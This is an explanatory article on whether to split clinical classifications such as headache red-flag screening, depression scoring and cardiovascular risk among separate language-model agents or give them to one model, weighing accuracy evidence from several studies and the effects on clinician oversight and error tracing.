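# Splitting a clinical classification among separate language-model agents: effects on oversight and error

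## How a clinical judgement is split among several language models

Clinicians often build a judgement out of smaller ones. Whether a headache is dangerous depends on findings such as a stiff neck or a swollen optic nerve, and a diagnosis of major depression depends on how many of nine symptoms a patient has. Some research groups divide the work among language models in a similar way. A separate model call assesses each finding, and a rule or another model combines the results into a final label. Other groups give the whole judgement to one model. A third approach uses models only to find the facts in a patient's notes, which ordinary software then combines. The choice affects how often the system is wrong and how easily a doctor can notice its errors.

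### Models and agents

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Given a clinical note and a question, it continues the text with an answer. Each such exchange is known as a call. The model has no access to text from earlier calls unless the surrounding software includes it in the new input.

Papers differ in how strictly they define "agent". *A conversational multi-agent AI system for automated plant phenotyping* calls a model an agent once it has a prompt that fixes its role and access to outside tools. Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, uses a stricter definition, in which an agent works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, taking in the results and revising the next step. Containing a language model is not enough for a system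 to qualify. Many of the "agents" in clinical classification would not meet this definition, because they receive a note and one question, answer it and stop, but they are still called agents. A feature agent is a separate language-model call, with its own instructions, that judges one clinical feature. A clinical feature is a named finding that has a clinical definition and counts towards the final judgement.

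An orchestrator, a model that decides which feature agents to call and gathers their outputs, comes closer to Ahn's definition. According to the glossary in Kantor's *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research* (2026), an orchestrator also breaks the user's goal into subtasks and monitors the intermediate results.

### Features and the rules that combine them

Medicine broke its judgements into defined features long before language models, largely because unaided judgement is unreliable. Doctors' unstructured estimates of the chance of a brain bleed appear to be poorly calibrated, according to *Diagnostic evaluation of suspected aneurysmal subarachnoid hemorrhage after negative CT* (Rawson, Somani and colleagues, 2026). *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues,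 2026) cites surveys in which fewer than half of clinicians regularly used a formal risk calculator for heart disease, and those who relied on their own judgement tended to underestimate risk. A fixed list of features makes everyone look for the same things. The list also needs an aggregation rule to turn the feature verdicts into a label, and medicine uses several quite different rules.

The simplest rule for combining findings is "any one present". The Ottawa rule for bleeding around the brain, which Rawson and colleagues describe, covers alert adults with a new headache that peaked within an hour, no neurological deficit and no injury. It calls for investigation if the patient has any of six features: age 40 or over, neck pain or stiffness, a witnessed loss of consciousness, onset during exertion, a headache that peaks instantly, or limited neck flexion. Rules of this type usually miss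 few cases but flag many patients who don't have the condition. Pooled over eight studies, the Ottawa rule caught 99.5% of bleeds and cleared only about 24% of the patients who had none.

Headache "red flags" work the same way but cover more causes. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis*, extracted 141 features from ten North American guidelines and condensed them into seven:

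- thunderclap onset, a sudden severe headache that peaks within an hour
- meningismus, the signs of irritated membranes around the brain, such as a stiff neck
- papilloedema, a swelling of the optic nerve where it enters the eye
- temporal arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries at the temple
- systemic illness
- a focal neurological deficit, such as weakness on one side
- the "worst headache of my life" in someone aged 40 or over

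Age 40 appears on both lists, but it is enough by itself in the Ottawa rule and counts only together with "worst" in the list of seven. So even a well-studied judgement has no single natural set of parts, and the system's designer has to choose a set.

According to StatPearls' *Major Depressive Disorder* (2025), the American psychiatric manual DSM-5 requires at least five of nine symptoms for a diagnosis of major depression: low mood, loss of interest or pleasure, guilt or worthlessness, lack of energy, poor concentration, appetite change, slowed or agitated movement, disturbed sleep, and suicidal thoughts. At least one must be a core symptom, either low mood or loss of interest or pleasure. The symptoms must also impair the patient's life, and the clinician must rule out past mania.

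The PHQ-8 questionnaire covers the same symptoms apart from suicidal thoughts, but adds up points instead. Each item scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total between 0 and 24. *PHQ-8 Days* (Dhingra, Kroenke and colleagues, 2011) gives 10 as the usual threshold for clinically significant depression. The paper also applies the five-symptom rule to the same eight items, counting a symptom when the patient has had it on more than half the days. The two rules can disagree even when every feature verdict is the same. A patient who has poor sleep, exhaustion, no appetite and an inability to concentrate nearly every day, and no other symptoms, scores 12, which is above the threshold. The five-symptom rule gives "no major depression" for the same patient, because there are only four symptoms and none of them is core.

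Cardiovascular risk formulas are at the complex end of the range. *SCORE2 risk prediction algorithms* (2021), from a European working group, presents a formula that estimates the ten-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death from age, sex, smoking, systolic blood pressure, and total and HDL cholesterol. The formula weights each input, adjusts the weights with age, and recalibrates the result to one of four European regions. For a 50-year-old male smoker with a systolic pressure of 140 mmHg, total cholesterol of 5.5 mmol/L and HDL of 1.3 mmol/L, the estimated risk is 5.9% in a low-risk country and 14.0% in a very high-risk one. Age-specific thresholds then turn the percentage into a risk category. A doctor can add up a PHQ-8 at the bedside but needs a chart or a computer for SCORE2.

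### One patient, four designs

Suppose an emergency department note describes a 52-year-old woman with a sudden severe headache since this morning, a temperature of 38.9 °C and a neck that is stiff on flexion. Her strength and speech are normal, and the note contains nothing about her eyes. The combination is worrying because sudden onset raises the possibility of a bleed, and *Headache Attributed to Infection* lists fever and neck stiffness among the most predictive signs of infection in the central nervous system. The system must classify whether she needs urgent investigation, using the seven red flags and the "any one present" rule.

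In the single-model baseline, one call makes the whole judgement from the same inputs. In its simplest form, the call reads the note and returns only a label. The record then contains the prompt, the note and the word "urgent", which is the correct label. The record would be identical if the model had missed the stiff neck and based the label on the fever alone.

An itemised single call also uses one call, but the prompt asks for a separate verdict on every feature. Ferreira Santos and colleagues used a prompt of this general kind for cardiovascular risk. One call returned the risk factors, a decision on whether SCORE2 applied, a percentage, a category and a short justification, all as structured data. For the headache patient the output might look like this:

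| Red flag | Verdict | Words quoted from the note |
|---|---|---|
| Thunderclap onset | yes | "sudden severe headache" |
| Meningismus | yes | "neck stiff on flexion" |
| Systemic illness | yes | "temperature 38.9 °C" |
| Focal neurological deficit | no | "strength and speech normal" |
| Papilloedema | no | none |
| Temporal arteritis | no | none |
| Worst headache of life, age 40 or over | no | none |

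Each row is an intermediate output that gives a verdict on one feature before the model produces the final label. The papilloedema row says "no", but the patient has no documented eye examination, and the yes/no format has no way to show this. A third value, such as "not documented", would distinguish a missing record from a negative finding. The model also writes the rows in order, so its early verdicts are part of the text from which it predicts the later ones.

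With one feature agent per red flag, seven calls each receive the whole note and the definition of a single flag. The verdicts may be identical to those in the table, but no agent receives another's answer, and an engineer can read, edit and rerun the instructions for meningismus without changing the other six. The verdicts are still not statistically independent. If all seven calls go to the same model, they may share its weaknesses and so make correlated errors, mistakes that fall on the same cases more often than chance predicts. Either fixed code or a further model call then combines the seven verdicts into a label. Using fixed code is called deterministic aggregation, because the same verdicts always give the same label. A model call does not guarantee this.

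In the last design, an orchestrator chooses which agents to run. In the system that Wu and colleagues built, it first writes a short routing decision that lists the agents to call, gives a reason of at most 30 words, and quotes the note directly. For this patient it would probably name thunderclap, meningismus and systemic illness, and only those three agents would run. The record would then include the routing decision and a trace of which calls ran, but not verdicts from the other four agents. A missing papilloedema verdict would mean only that the papilloedema agent did not run. Small models sometimes named an agent and then failed to call it, so Wu and colleagues added a function that finds and runs the missing agents. That function does not catch a red flag that the orchestrator left off its list.

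### What an overseer may want from the record

The overseer may be the treating doctor or someone who audits the system months later. Either may want to see a sub-judgement, check it against the patient's record, correct it, or find the source of a wrong label. A system can meet one of these aims without meeting the others.

Kantor points out that an agentic system's output may rest on dozens or even thousands of model calls whose content the user often never sees. If a verdict is recorded only in a log file that no clinician opens, the record may help an auditor but not the doctor.

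A reviewer can check a positive verdict in a few seconds by finding the quotation that supports it, such as "neck stiff on flexion", in the note. Negative verdicts are harder to check because an absent finding usually has no quotation, so the reviewer has to read the whole note. This is a problem for a screening rule, where a missed red flag is the error that matters most.

The effect of correcting a verdict depends on how the system combines the verdicts. Suppose the doctor bends the woman's neck, finds it supple and changes the meningismus verdict to "no". If fixed code combines the verdicts, it recomputes the label, which stays "urgent" because two other flags remain. If a model writes the final label, a rerun may ignore the change or alter the label for an unrelated reason. If the system returns only a label, the doctor can't edit individual verdicts and can only overrule the whole result.

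A longer record should make it easier to locate a fault. If the orchestrated system had labelled this patient "not urgent", the triage nurse might not have written down the stiff neck, the orchestrator might have left meningismus and the other relevant flags off its list, the agents might have run and answered wrongly, or the combining step might have dropped their answers. Someone can use the stored steps to tell these apart. However, each extra step can also go wrong, and a mistake in one can pass into later components or the final label (error propagation). Ahn argues that evaluators should therefore test the whole workflow, including the choice of tools and the intermediate products, because testing the final output alone is insufficient.

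### Other ways to divide the work

Systems with several agents often divide the work by something other than feature, such as by stage, where one call gathers findings, another interprets them and a third makes the diagnosis. *Autonomous radiotherapy planning via agentic orchestration* presents a system with seven agents, the same number as in the headache system, but they work in sequence. Some analyse the radiation dose and the images, one proposes a plan, a critic can send it back, and another carries it out. Later stages depend on earlier ones, so if the gathering stage omits a fever, no later stage receives it. In a split by feature, the agent checking for meningismus still has the full note even if another agent misses the fever.

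Other systems assign each agent a medical specialty. Lee, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Automated Clinical Problem Detection from SOAP Notes*, had a manager model recruit five "specialists", such as a cardiologist or a nephrologist, to decide whether a hospital patient had heart failure, kidney injury or sepsis. All five ran on the same underlying model, and each answered the entire question. They then read one another's reasoning and could change their votes, for up to three rounds, until at least 80% agreed. If a team failed to agree, a new one replaced it, at most twice, after which the manager decided. In the recorded debate, an agent may weigh blood tests, urine output and medication together in a single paragraph, so a reader cannot simply look up the verdict on one finding.

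In plain voting, a simpler scheme, several calls answer the same question from the same inputs, and the majority answer wins. This can remove random slips but not errors that every voter shares, and Kantor warns that agents with the same weights (the learned numbers inside a model) can fail in correlated ways. Designers can also mix these schemes, for instance by taking three votes on each red flag. A comparison that reports only "multi-agent" against "single model" doesn't identify which kind of split it tested.

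### How studies score these systems

Every score compares the system's answers with a reference standard, the labels experts gave the same cases. Experts also disagree with each other about these labels. In the study by Ferreira Santos and colleagues, for example, the three cardiologists who set the reference standard initially differed on 3 of 30 cases and settled them by discussion.

Precision is the share of the system's positive verdicts that are correct. Recall, which medical papers usually call sensitivity, is the share of true positives that the system finds. Say the experts gave the headache patient three red flags, and a system reports four, two of them correct. Precision is 2/4, or 0.50, and recall is 2/3, or 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

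$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.50 \times 0.67}{0.50 + 0.67} \approx 0.57$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Studies prefer it to the percentage of correct answers, which can hide a high rate of false alarms. On 420 hospital notes, the single-model baseline of Lee and colleagues found 96 of 129 sepsis cases, raised 78 false alarms and correctly cleared 213 patients. It was right on 74% of the notes, but nearly half its alarms were false. Its precision was 0.55, its recall 0.74 and its F1 0.63. Lee and colleagues calculated these scores over all notes for one disease at a time, whereas Wu and colleagues calculated them for each patient and then averaged them, so F1 scores from the two studies are not on the same scale.

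Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Suppose a system and the experts each label 8 of 20 headaches dangerous and agree on 16 of the 20, an observed agreement of 0.80. Two raters who labelled 40% of cases dangerous at random would agree with probability 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. For ordered categories such as low, high and very high risk, researchers often use quadratic weights, which count an error of two categories four times as heavily as an error of one. Ferreira Santos and colleagues used these weights and found that eight practising clinicians reached a pooled kappa of 0.52 against the expert committee, so a system that falls short of 1 may still match ordinary practice.

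For scores such as the PHQ-8 total, studies can report the mean absolute error, which is the average distance from the true number. If three patients have true totals of 8, 14 and 20 and the system gives 10, 13 and 17, the errors are 2, 1 and 3, and the mean is 2 points. Even an error this small on a 24-point scale can change a patient's classification. The first patient's score rises from 8 to 10 and crosses the threshold for depression, while the third patient's score stays well above the threshold despite a larger error.

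## The case for one agent per clinical feature

A usable definition of a clinical feature is long. The instructions for "thunderclap headache" have to state how severe the pain must be, how quickly it must peak and which phrases or abbreviations a doctor might write for it. Seven such definitions make a long prompt, and a model given all of them at once may mix them up or skip some. A feature agent receives only the definition it needs, so the designer can make it as detailed as the feature requires.

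Separate calls also prevent one verdict from influencing another. In an itemised single call, a "yes" for thunderclap onset may influence the later verdict on meningismus, whereas a separate meningismus agent never receives that answer. Separate agents are also easier to maintain, because editing one definition changes the prompt for that feature alone rather than the prompt behind every verdict, as it would in an itemised single call.

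The same reasoning appears outside medicine. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents a software framework in which language models grade texts against a checklist, with a separate call for each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch expect this to stop the model from confusing criteria. They add that developers can then measure the reliability of each criterion, and that the reason recorded with each verdict shows what to fix. A single itemised call can provide those last two benefits too, because it returns a verdict and a reason for each feature. The remaining arguments for separate calls are therefore the fuller definitions, the isolation and the ease of replacement.

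### The secondary-headache study

Wu and colleagues tested the design on secondary headaches, which are headaches caused by another condition. They reduced the ten guidelines to seven red flags by keeping the features that the guidelines listed consistently, even if some left them out. Only four of the ten include temporal arteritis, for example. They also merged different wordings of the same idea, so "neck stiffness" and "signs of meningeal irritation" both became meningismus. The merged descriptions became the guideline text for each agent. Wu and colleagues mention other recognised warning signs in their introduction, including pregnancy, recent injury and pain set off by coughing, but none of these three has its own agent.

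The 90 test cases came from published reports. The researchers searched the titles in PMC-Patients, a collection of 167,000 patient summaries, for red-flag terms. They found 97 candidates, and two headache specialists kept 70 of them. Another 20 cases came from news articles and journals. One specialist then assigned the red flags, the other reviewed the assignments, and they resolved disagreements by discussion. Because the second specialist saw the first one's labels, the study does not measure how often two experts working separately would have agreed.

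Thunderclap onset was the most common flag, with 22 cases, followed by meningismus with 20 and systemic illness with 18. Papilloedema had 9, temporal arteritis and "worst headache" had 8 each, and focal deficits had 4. The total is 89, or about one flag per case, although the specialists could assign several. With so few true flags per patient, a single false one sharply lowers a system's score. A system that finds the one true flag and adds a false one has a precision of 0.50 on that case and an F1 of 0.67.

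Each run used the same model for the orchestrator and all the specialists. The agents that the orchestrator listed worked in parallel, and each answered yes or no with an explanation. A function ran any listed agent that the orchestrator failed to call. Other safeguards recovered badly formatted routing decisions and kept one agent's failure from stopping the rest.

The researchers compared two kinds of prompt. For thunderclap headache, the bare question asked only whether the patient had one, with a brief explanation. The guideline prompt added a definition, nine phrases to look for and a rule for answering yes. One of the phrases, "first or worst headache of patient's life", describes a related red flag that has its own agent. The rule still requires a sudden onset and a rapid peak, but the phrase gives the thunderclap agent a reason to answer yes when it sees the other red flag. Using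 separate calls cannot remove this overlap, because the designer wrote it into the definitions.

Wu and colleagues ran both prompts on the single model and on the agents, using five open models with between 8 and 30 billion parameters. Hospitals can run models of this size on their own machines. The F1 scores were as follows, with a last column that subtracts the better single-model score from the better agent score:

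| Model | Single model, bare question | Single model, guideline prompt | Agents, bare question | Agents, guideline prompt | Best agents minus best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-30b | 0.542 | 0.495 | 0.563 | 0.605 | +0.063 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.474 | 0.459 | 0.469 | 0.568 | +0.094 |
| Qwen-14b | 0.568 | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.603 | +0.035 |
| Qwen-8b | 0.557 | 0.520 | 0.376 | 0.594 | +0.037 |
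| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.530 | 0.508 | 0.408 | 0.519 | −0.011 |

### What the headache scores support

With guideline prompts, the agents did better than the single-model setup on all five models. With bare questions that supplied no definitions, they did worse on four of the five, and Qwen-8b's score fell from 0.557 to 0.376.

The effect of the guideline text is the best evidence for the argument about definitions. With every language model tested, adding the text raised the agents' F1, by between 0.042 and 0.218, and lowered the single model's F1. The single model's recall also fell each time, for example from 0.806 to 0.700 on Qwen-30b, so it missed more of the true flags with seven definitions in the prompt. This fits Wu and colleagues' suggestion that a single model has difficulty making full use of such a long prompt.

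It also suggests why the agents did so badly on questions without definitions. A single call that asks about seven red flags includes all seven names, which help the model distinguish the findings. An agent that receives only the word "meningismus" lacks that context, but a definition can restore it.

However, the comparison between the two guideline arms overstates the agents' advantage, because the guideline text made the single model worse. A hospital choosing between the designs would use the better prompt for each, which for the single model was always the question alone. When each design gets its better prompt, the agents' average lead shrinks from 0.070 to 0.044.

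According to the paper's abstract, the agents had the highest score across models, but on Llama-3.1-8b the single model with a bare question had a slightly higher average F1, at 0.530 against 0.519. With 90 cases, a single case that scored 1 under one design and 0 under the other would produce a gap of this size. The agents led the guideline-prompted single model on Llama by the same amount, and neither difference supports a conclusion. The Llama agents had higher average precision and higher average recall than the single model with the bare question, but their average F1 was lower because the study calculates F1 case by case, and a case with high precision and low recall, or the reverse, pulls the average down.

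The abstract also describes the gains as more pronounced in smaller models, but between the two guideline arms, they were largest in the two biggest models, at 0.110 for Qwen-30b and 0.109 for GPT-OSS-20b, and smallest in Llama-3.1-8b. GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen-30b also gained the most over the better single-model prompt. The results have no confidence intervals, so the exact ranking may not mean much, but they don't show that splitting makes up for a small model.

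It is also unclear how much of the gain came from splitting. A red flag reached the output only if the orchestrator listed it and the specialist then confirmed it. Two checks in a row should remove false positives, and precision did rise on all five models. The study had no arm that ran all seven agents on every patient without an orchestrator, so its results cannot separate the effect of this filter from the effect of giving each feature its own call. The orchestrator can also discard a true flag before any specialist reviews the case.

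One of the paper's examples may show this. Specialists had labeled a patient with a fungal infection as having systemic illness and meningismus. The output from Llama-3.1-8b contained a correct verdict on systemic illness but none on meningismus, which suggests that the meningismus agent never ran. Qwen-30b got both labels right. Its meningismus agent based the answer on spinal fluid tests that pointed to meningitis, and cited headache and fever as the signs of irritation without mentioning a stiff neck. The agent had in effect inferred the sign from the diagnosis, which a reader would discover only from the rationale.

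For a screening tool, the number of missed flags matters more than F1. On four of the five models, the agents with guideline prompts had the highest recall. On Qwen-30b, the single model with the bare question had slightly higher recall than the best agents (0.806 against 0.796), so the agents' advantage there came entirely from fewer false flags.

The largest gap in the evidence is that the study included no patients with ordinary headaches. All 90 patients had a secondary headache with at least one red flag, so under the "any one present" rule a program that always answered "urgent" would have been right every time. The study could count false flags in patients who had a different red flag, but not false alarms in patients who had none. Wu and colleagues consider an F1 of 0.605 too low for clinical use, but they expect the greatest value from a later version that reads notes in the background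 and alerts doctors to possible red flags. Most headaches in primary care are harmless, so such a system's usefulness would depend heavily on its false-alarm rate, which this study could not measure. A study from RAND, an American research organisation, also gives reason to doubt that splitting helps at all.

### Depression scoring and worked examples

Depression questionnaires seem well suited to feature agents because they consist of separate items. For *AI Psychiatrist Assistant*, Greene, Blair and colleagues (2026) built a four-agent system that reads interview transcripts. The first agent describes the patient's symptoms and risk factors, and the second evaluates that description and sends it back for revision. The third predicts the symptom scores, and the fourth combines all of this into an overview and classifies the patient as depressed or not. This final classification was correct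 78% of the time, which Greene and colleagues describe as comparable to a human expert.

The reported gain in symptom scoring came from giving the scoring agent worked examples, which were excerpts from other interviews with their known scores. On items scored from 0 to 3, the agent's mean absolute error was 0.619 points with the examples and 0.796 without them. Both versions used the same scoring agent, so the 22% reduction doesn't measure the effect of splitting the task among agents.

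The system did not split the work by symptom either. *Clinical Understanding*, a page from an independent project that rebuilt the system, describes two calls to the language model for each patient. One extracts quotations for all eight PHQ-8 symptoms, and the other scores all eight. Between the calls, the software finds the two most similar excerpts for each symptom, so the scoring prompt can contain up to 16. The scoring step is therefore a single itemised call within a "multi-agent" system. A designer can thus supply separate material for each feature in one call. In the headache study, however, a single prompt with seven definitions did worse than one with none.

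The average error leaves out some of the difficult items, because the model can leave an item unscored when the transcript doesn't support a score. According to *Clinical Understanding*, switching to a medical model lowered the error further, to 0.505, but that version also scored fewer items, so its lower error may partly reflect easier items.

Even the benefit of worked examples has been hard to reproduce. *Paper Reproduction Results (Current Status)*, from the same project, records an early run that came close to the published figures, with an error of 0.609 with examples and 0.776 without. The developers then made the pipeline reject any quotation it could not find in the transcript and sample each answer several times. After those changes, the version without examples did better. They later found that the two versions had used different prompts even when the search returned no examples.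 After they fixed this, the error was 0.657 with examples and 0.608 without, on a test set of 41 patients. These results do not overturn Greene and colleagues' finding, because the new pipeline differs too much from the original, but they do show that the gain depends on the surrounding software.

*Why Few-Shot May Not Beat Zero-Shot* (2026), the project's own analysis, concludes that the system lacked evidence, not knowledge of the scoring rules. PHQ-8 scores depend on how many days in the past two weeks a symptom was present, and the interviews often don't mention this. In the run after the quotation check was added, only 50 of 328 item assessments had any examples attached, and in the corrected run the model scored only about half of the items. Eight feature agents would read the same transcript, so they would lack the same facts.

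### The halo effect

The claim that isolation improves the verdicts draws on research into human raters. In a halo effect, a rater's general impression of someone affects ratings that should be separate. A psychiatrist who decides early on that a patient is depressed might score poor appetite and poor concentration higher than the patient's answers justify. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence of the effect going back to Edward Thorndike in 1920, and follows the usual advice to judge each criterion separately.

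A correlation between two ratings doesn't prove a halo effect. Good writers tend to have both good grammar and good arguments, and people with depression often have several symptoms at once. A study of halo has to estimate how much more the ratings agree than the real qualities of the essay or patient would explain.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did this for language models that grade essays. The audit covered 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English and 12 models. Sunkavalli pre-registered it, which means fixing the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. The analysis uses a statistical model of how likely a rater is to give score level $k$ instead of the level below it:

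$$\log \frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \alpha - \delta - \rho - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta$ is the quality of the essay, $\alpha$ the severity of the rater, $\delta$ the difficulty of the skill, $\rho$ an adjustment for repeated scoring and $\tau_k$ the height of the step to level $k$. The fitted model gives an expected score for each skill on each essay, and the residual is the actual score minus the expected score. If a rater's expected score is 120 on each of two skills and the rater gives 160 on both, both residuals are +40. If a rater's residuals on different skills rise and fall together across essays, something other than the modelled essay quality is linking them. Sunkavalli's measure of halo is the correlation between two skills' residuals, averaged over all pairs of skills.

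On the Portuguese essays, which have five skill scores, the models' residual correlation averaged 0.264, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. For comparison, trained human raters who scored two sets of English essays had a residual correlation between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other, for a pooled figure of 0.148. The hypothesis required the models to exceed the humans by more than 0.10, and the difference was 0.116.

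This comparison put models grading Portuguese essays against people grading English ones, with different scoring rubrics. Sunkavalli therefore had the models score the same two English sets on the same traits as the human raters, and fitted models and humans together. This reversed the result. The models' median halo was 0.19 on the first set, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and 0.37 on the second, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. No model exceeded the human rater with the stronger halo on either set.

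Sunkavalli still calls the question unresolved, with good reason. The measure depends heavily on which raters go into the statistical model. The same human raters scored between 0.00 and 0.26 when fitted alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when fitted together with the language models. The second comparison was also unplanned. It came after the first result was known and an independent review had criticised the first comparison, and Sunkavalli acknowledges that a negative first result might not have prompted the same check. A pre-registered study that compares models and humans on the same essays could settle the matter.

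The audit's test of separate calls bears more directly on feature agents. Six of the cheaper models rescored 125 essays, with a separate call for each of the five skills. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. This test was also exploratory, but it compared the same models on the same essays, so it avoids the mismatch between languages and rubrics. The result supports the claim that isolation makes verdicts more independent.

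Verdicts that are more independent are not necessarily more accurate, though. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of models that grade text, compared separate calls with one joint call across twelve models. When the models also had to give reasons, separate calls lowered the average F1 by 3.0 points. Without reasons, the difference was only 0.2 points. Asking for reasons helped the joint calls and hurt the separate ones, which is a problem for clinical feature agents because designers want a rationale with every verdict. Sunkavalli's test could not have detected this effect because the models had to answer within 100 tokens, which left no room to reason first.

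Results also vary by model. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested models that grade responses to prompts with images, found that GPT-4o did clearly worse when it judged all the criteria in one call, even though the prompt told the models to treat each criterion separately. Other models reacted differently. None of these tests used clinical notes. Wu and colleagues did not measure whether their headache agents' errors were less correlated than those of the single model.

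### Testing and replacing one agent

Scores for individual features can reveal faults that an overall score hides. Rao and Callison-Burch had a model judge 100 chatbot conversations on six criteria, one of which was the length of the reply. The model was right about length 81% of the time, but it found 70% of the replies that were too short and only 14% of those that were too long. From these figures, a developer can tell which instruction to rewrite. If the model judges each criterion in a separate call, rewriting that instruction doesn't affect the other five criteria.

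The headache study makes little use of this advantage. Wu and colleagues report averages over patients and give no scores for individual flags, so a reader cannot tell whether the papilloedema agent is better or worse than the meningismus agent. A score for the rarest flag, focal deficit, would mean little anyway, because with only four cases a single miss lowers recall by 25 percentage points.

Separate instructions also don't prevent agents from shifting together when they all run on the same model. In Sunkavalli's audit, all five model version changes shifted the average severity of the grades. The move from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores on the same essays by 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. If a provider updates a hosted model used by seven feature agents, all seven may shift at once, even though nobody has edited a prompt.

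Sunkavalli found that grading the same 20 essays with the old and new versions reliably detected four of the five shifts. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays. A hospital could keep a similar set of notes for each red flag and rerun it after every change. Each set would need enough positive cases to reveal missed findings, but the 90 published headache cases include only four with focal deficits.

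## The case for one model judging every feature together

A stiff neck can come from a strained muscle, a bleed or an infection. In the 52-year-old woman from the emergency department, the sudden headache suggests a possible bleed, and the fever suggests possible meningitis. The fever changes how the doctor should interpret the stiff neck and what to do next, since a suspected bleed calls for a scan and suspected bacterial meningitis calls for prompt antibiotics. A model that judges the whole case at once can consider the stiff neck and the fever together. This is the main argument against giving each feature its own agent.

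Each feature agent receives the whole note, so the meningismus agent has access to the fever. But it is instructed to apply one definition, and it returns one verdict. The combining step then gets a "yes" for meningismus and a "yes" for systemic illness, but no indication that together they suggest a single disease. Losing that connection is harmless under the "any one present" rule, because either flag is enough for "urgent". It matters more if the system has to rank patients by urgency or suggest a cause.

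The symptoms of depression have similar links. A patient who is tired, sleeps too much and can't concentrate has three of the nine symptoms, but an underactive thyroid could explain all three. Three agents that each judge one symptom could all answer correctly without any of them considering the thyroid.

Research on automated grading usually assumes that criteria don't interact in this way. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, defines them as explicit grading criteria divided into "mutually independent units". A holistic rubric gives one overall judgement, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions, and an atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a yes/no question. The seven red flags therefore form an atomic rubric, and the PHQ-8 is an analytic one. Findings in a sick patient often share a cause, so the assumption of independence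 fits medicine poorly.

A model that judges the whole case may also catch something the checklist leaves out. Suppose the note also included the woman's fall downstairs the day before. A recent injury is a recognised warning sign, but none of the seven agents covers it. A single model asked whether she needs urgent investigation could take the fall into account. An itemised single call could too, if its prompt allows findings outside the list.

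Finally, every extra call costs money and can fail. If each call has a 1% chance of returning nothing usable, the chance that at least one of seven fails is 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 6.8%. The system then needs a rule for the missing verdict.

### RAND's comparison of five grading methods

The best-known evidence that simple designs can win comes from outside medicine. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, the RAND study, tested five ways of using a language model to grade open-ended work:

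- **Single rubric:** one call receives the whole rubric and returns one score.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy searches for instructions that reduce the grading error.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model breaks the rubric into weighted subcriteria.
- **List of items:** a separate call gives a yes or no for each item on a checklist, and the system adds up the results.

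The researchers used four benchmarks with expert grades. PERSUADE has 235 school essays, and HarmBench has 596 responses to harmful requests, graded on how far they complied. BioTAQ has 48 long answers to specialist biology questions, and TwistDNA has 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA through a company's software interface. The five graders were Claude 3.5 Haiku and four OpenAI models, namely GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the smaller "mini" version of each. All date from 2024 or early 2025, and none is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering.

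Dev and colleagues measured error as the average distance from the expert score, as a fraction of the scale. Experts scored the essays from 1 to 6, so an error of 0.119 on them is about 0.6 of a point. The table gives the errors for the comparisons closest to the clinical question.

| Grader | Essays, single rubric | Essays, decomposed | Harmful requests, single rubric | Harmful requests, decomposed | Biology, single rubric | Biology, list of items |
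|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.105 | 0.196 | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.114 | 0.218 | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.146 | 0.251 | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.133 | 0.387 | 0.263 | 0.155 |

The single rubric had the lowest error, or tied for the lowest, in 15 of the 20 combinations of grader and benchmark across the four benchmarks. Decomposition did worse than the single rubric in all ten of its tests, although the difference was negligible with GPT-4.1 on the essays.

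The study's headline reduction in error, 9 to 25 percentage points, compares the single rubric with baseline graders, not with decomposition. The baseline on TwistDNA was GPT-4.1 nano, and the baseline on HarmBench was Prometheus, an older model trained for grading. Both baselines also used a single rubric, so the reduction mostly reflects stronger models. The fair measure of decomposition is the gap between it and the single rubric within each row of the table. That gap runs from 0.2 to 4.4 points on PERSUADE and from 9.1 to 25.4 on HarmBench.

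### Who wrote the subcriteria

OpenAI's o4-mini, rather than subject experts, produced the decomposed rubrics by turning each human rubric into a tree of criteria and subcriteria. An optimisation algorithm then chose the subcriterion weights that minimised error on 85 synthetic samples. GPT-4.1 had written each sample to match a target score, and o4-mini had checked them. A person reviewed the finished trees and made no changes.

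An example tree for the essays shows what can go wrong. It gives structure and coherence 49% of the total weight, and language and mechanics only 8%. One subcriterion requires evidence "from source texts", yet the instructions for the study's human graders state that the essays need not refer to any source. An essay that argued well from personal experience could therefore lose marks unfairly.

The weights also appear to have fitted the synthetic essays too closely. With GPT-4.1 mini as the grader, a tree of two criteria with three subcriteria each had an error of 0.090 on the synthetic essays and 0.142 on the real ones. Dev and colleagues suggest overfitting as an explanation.

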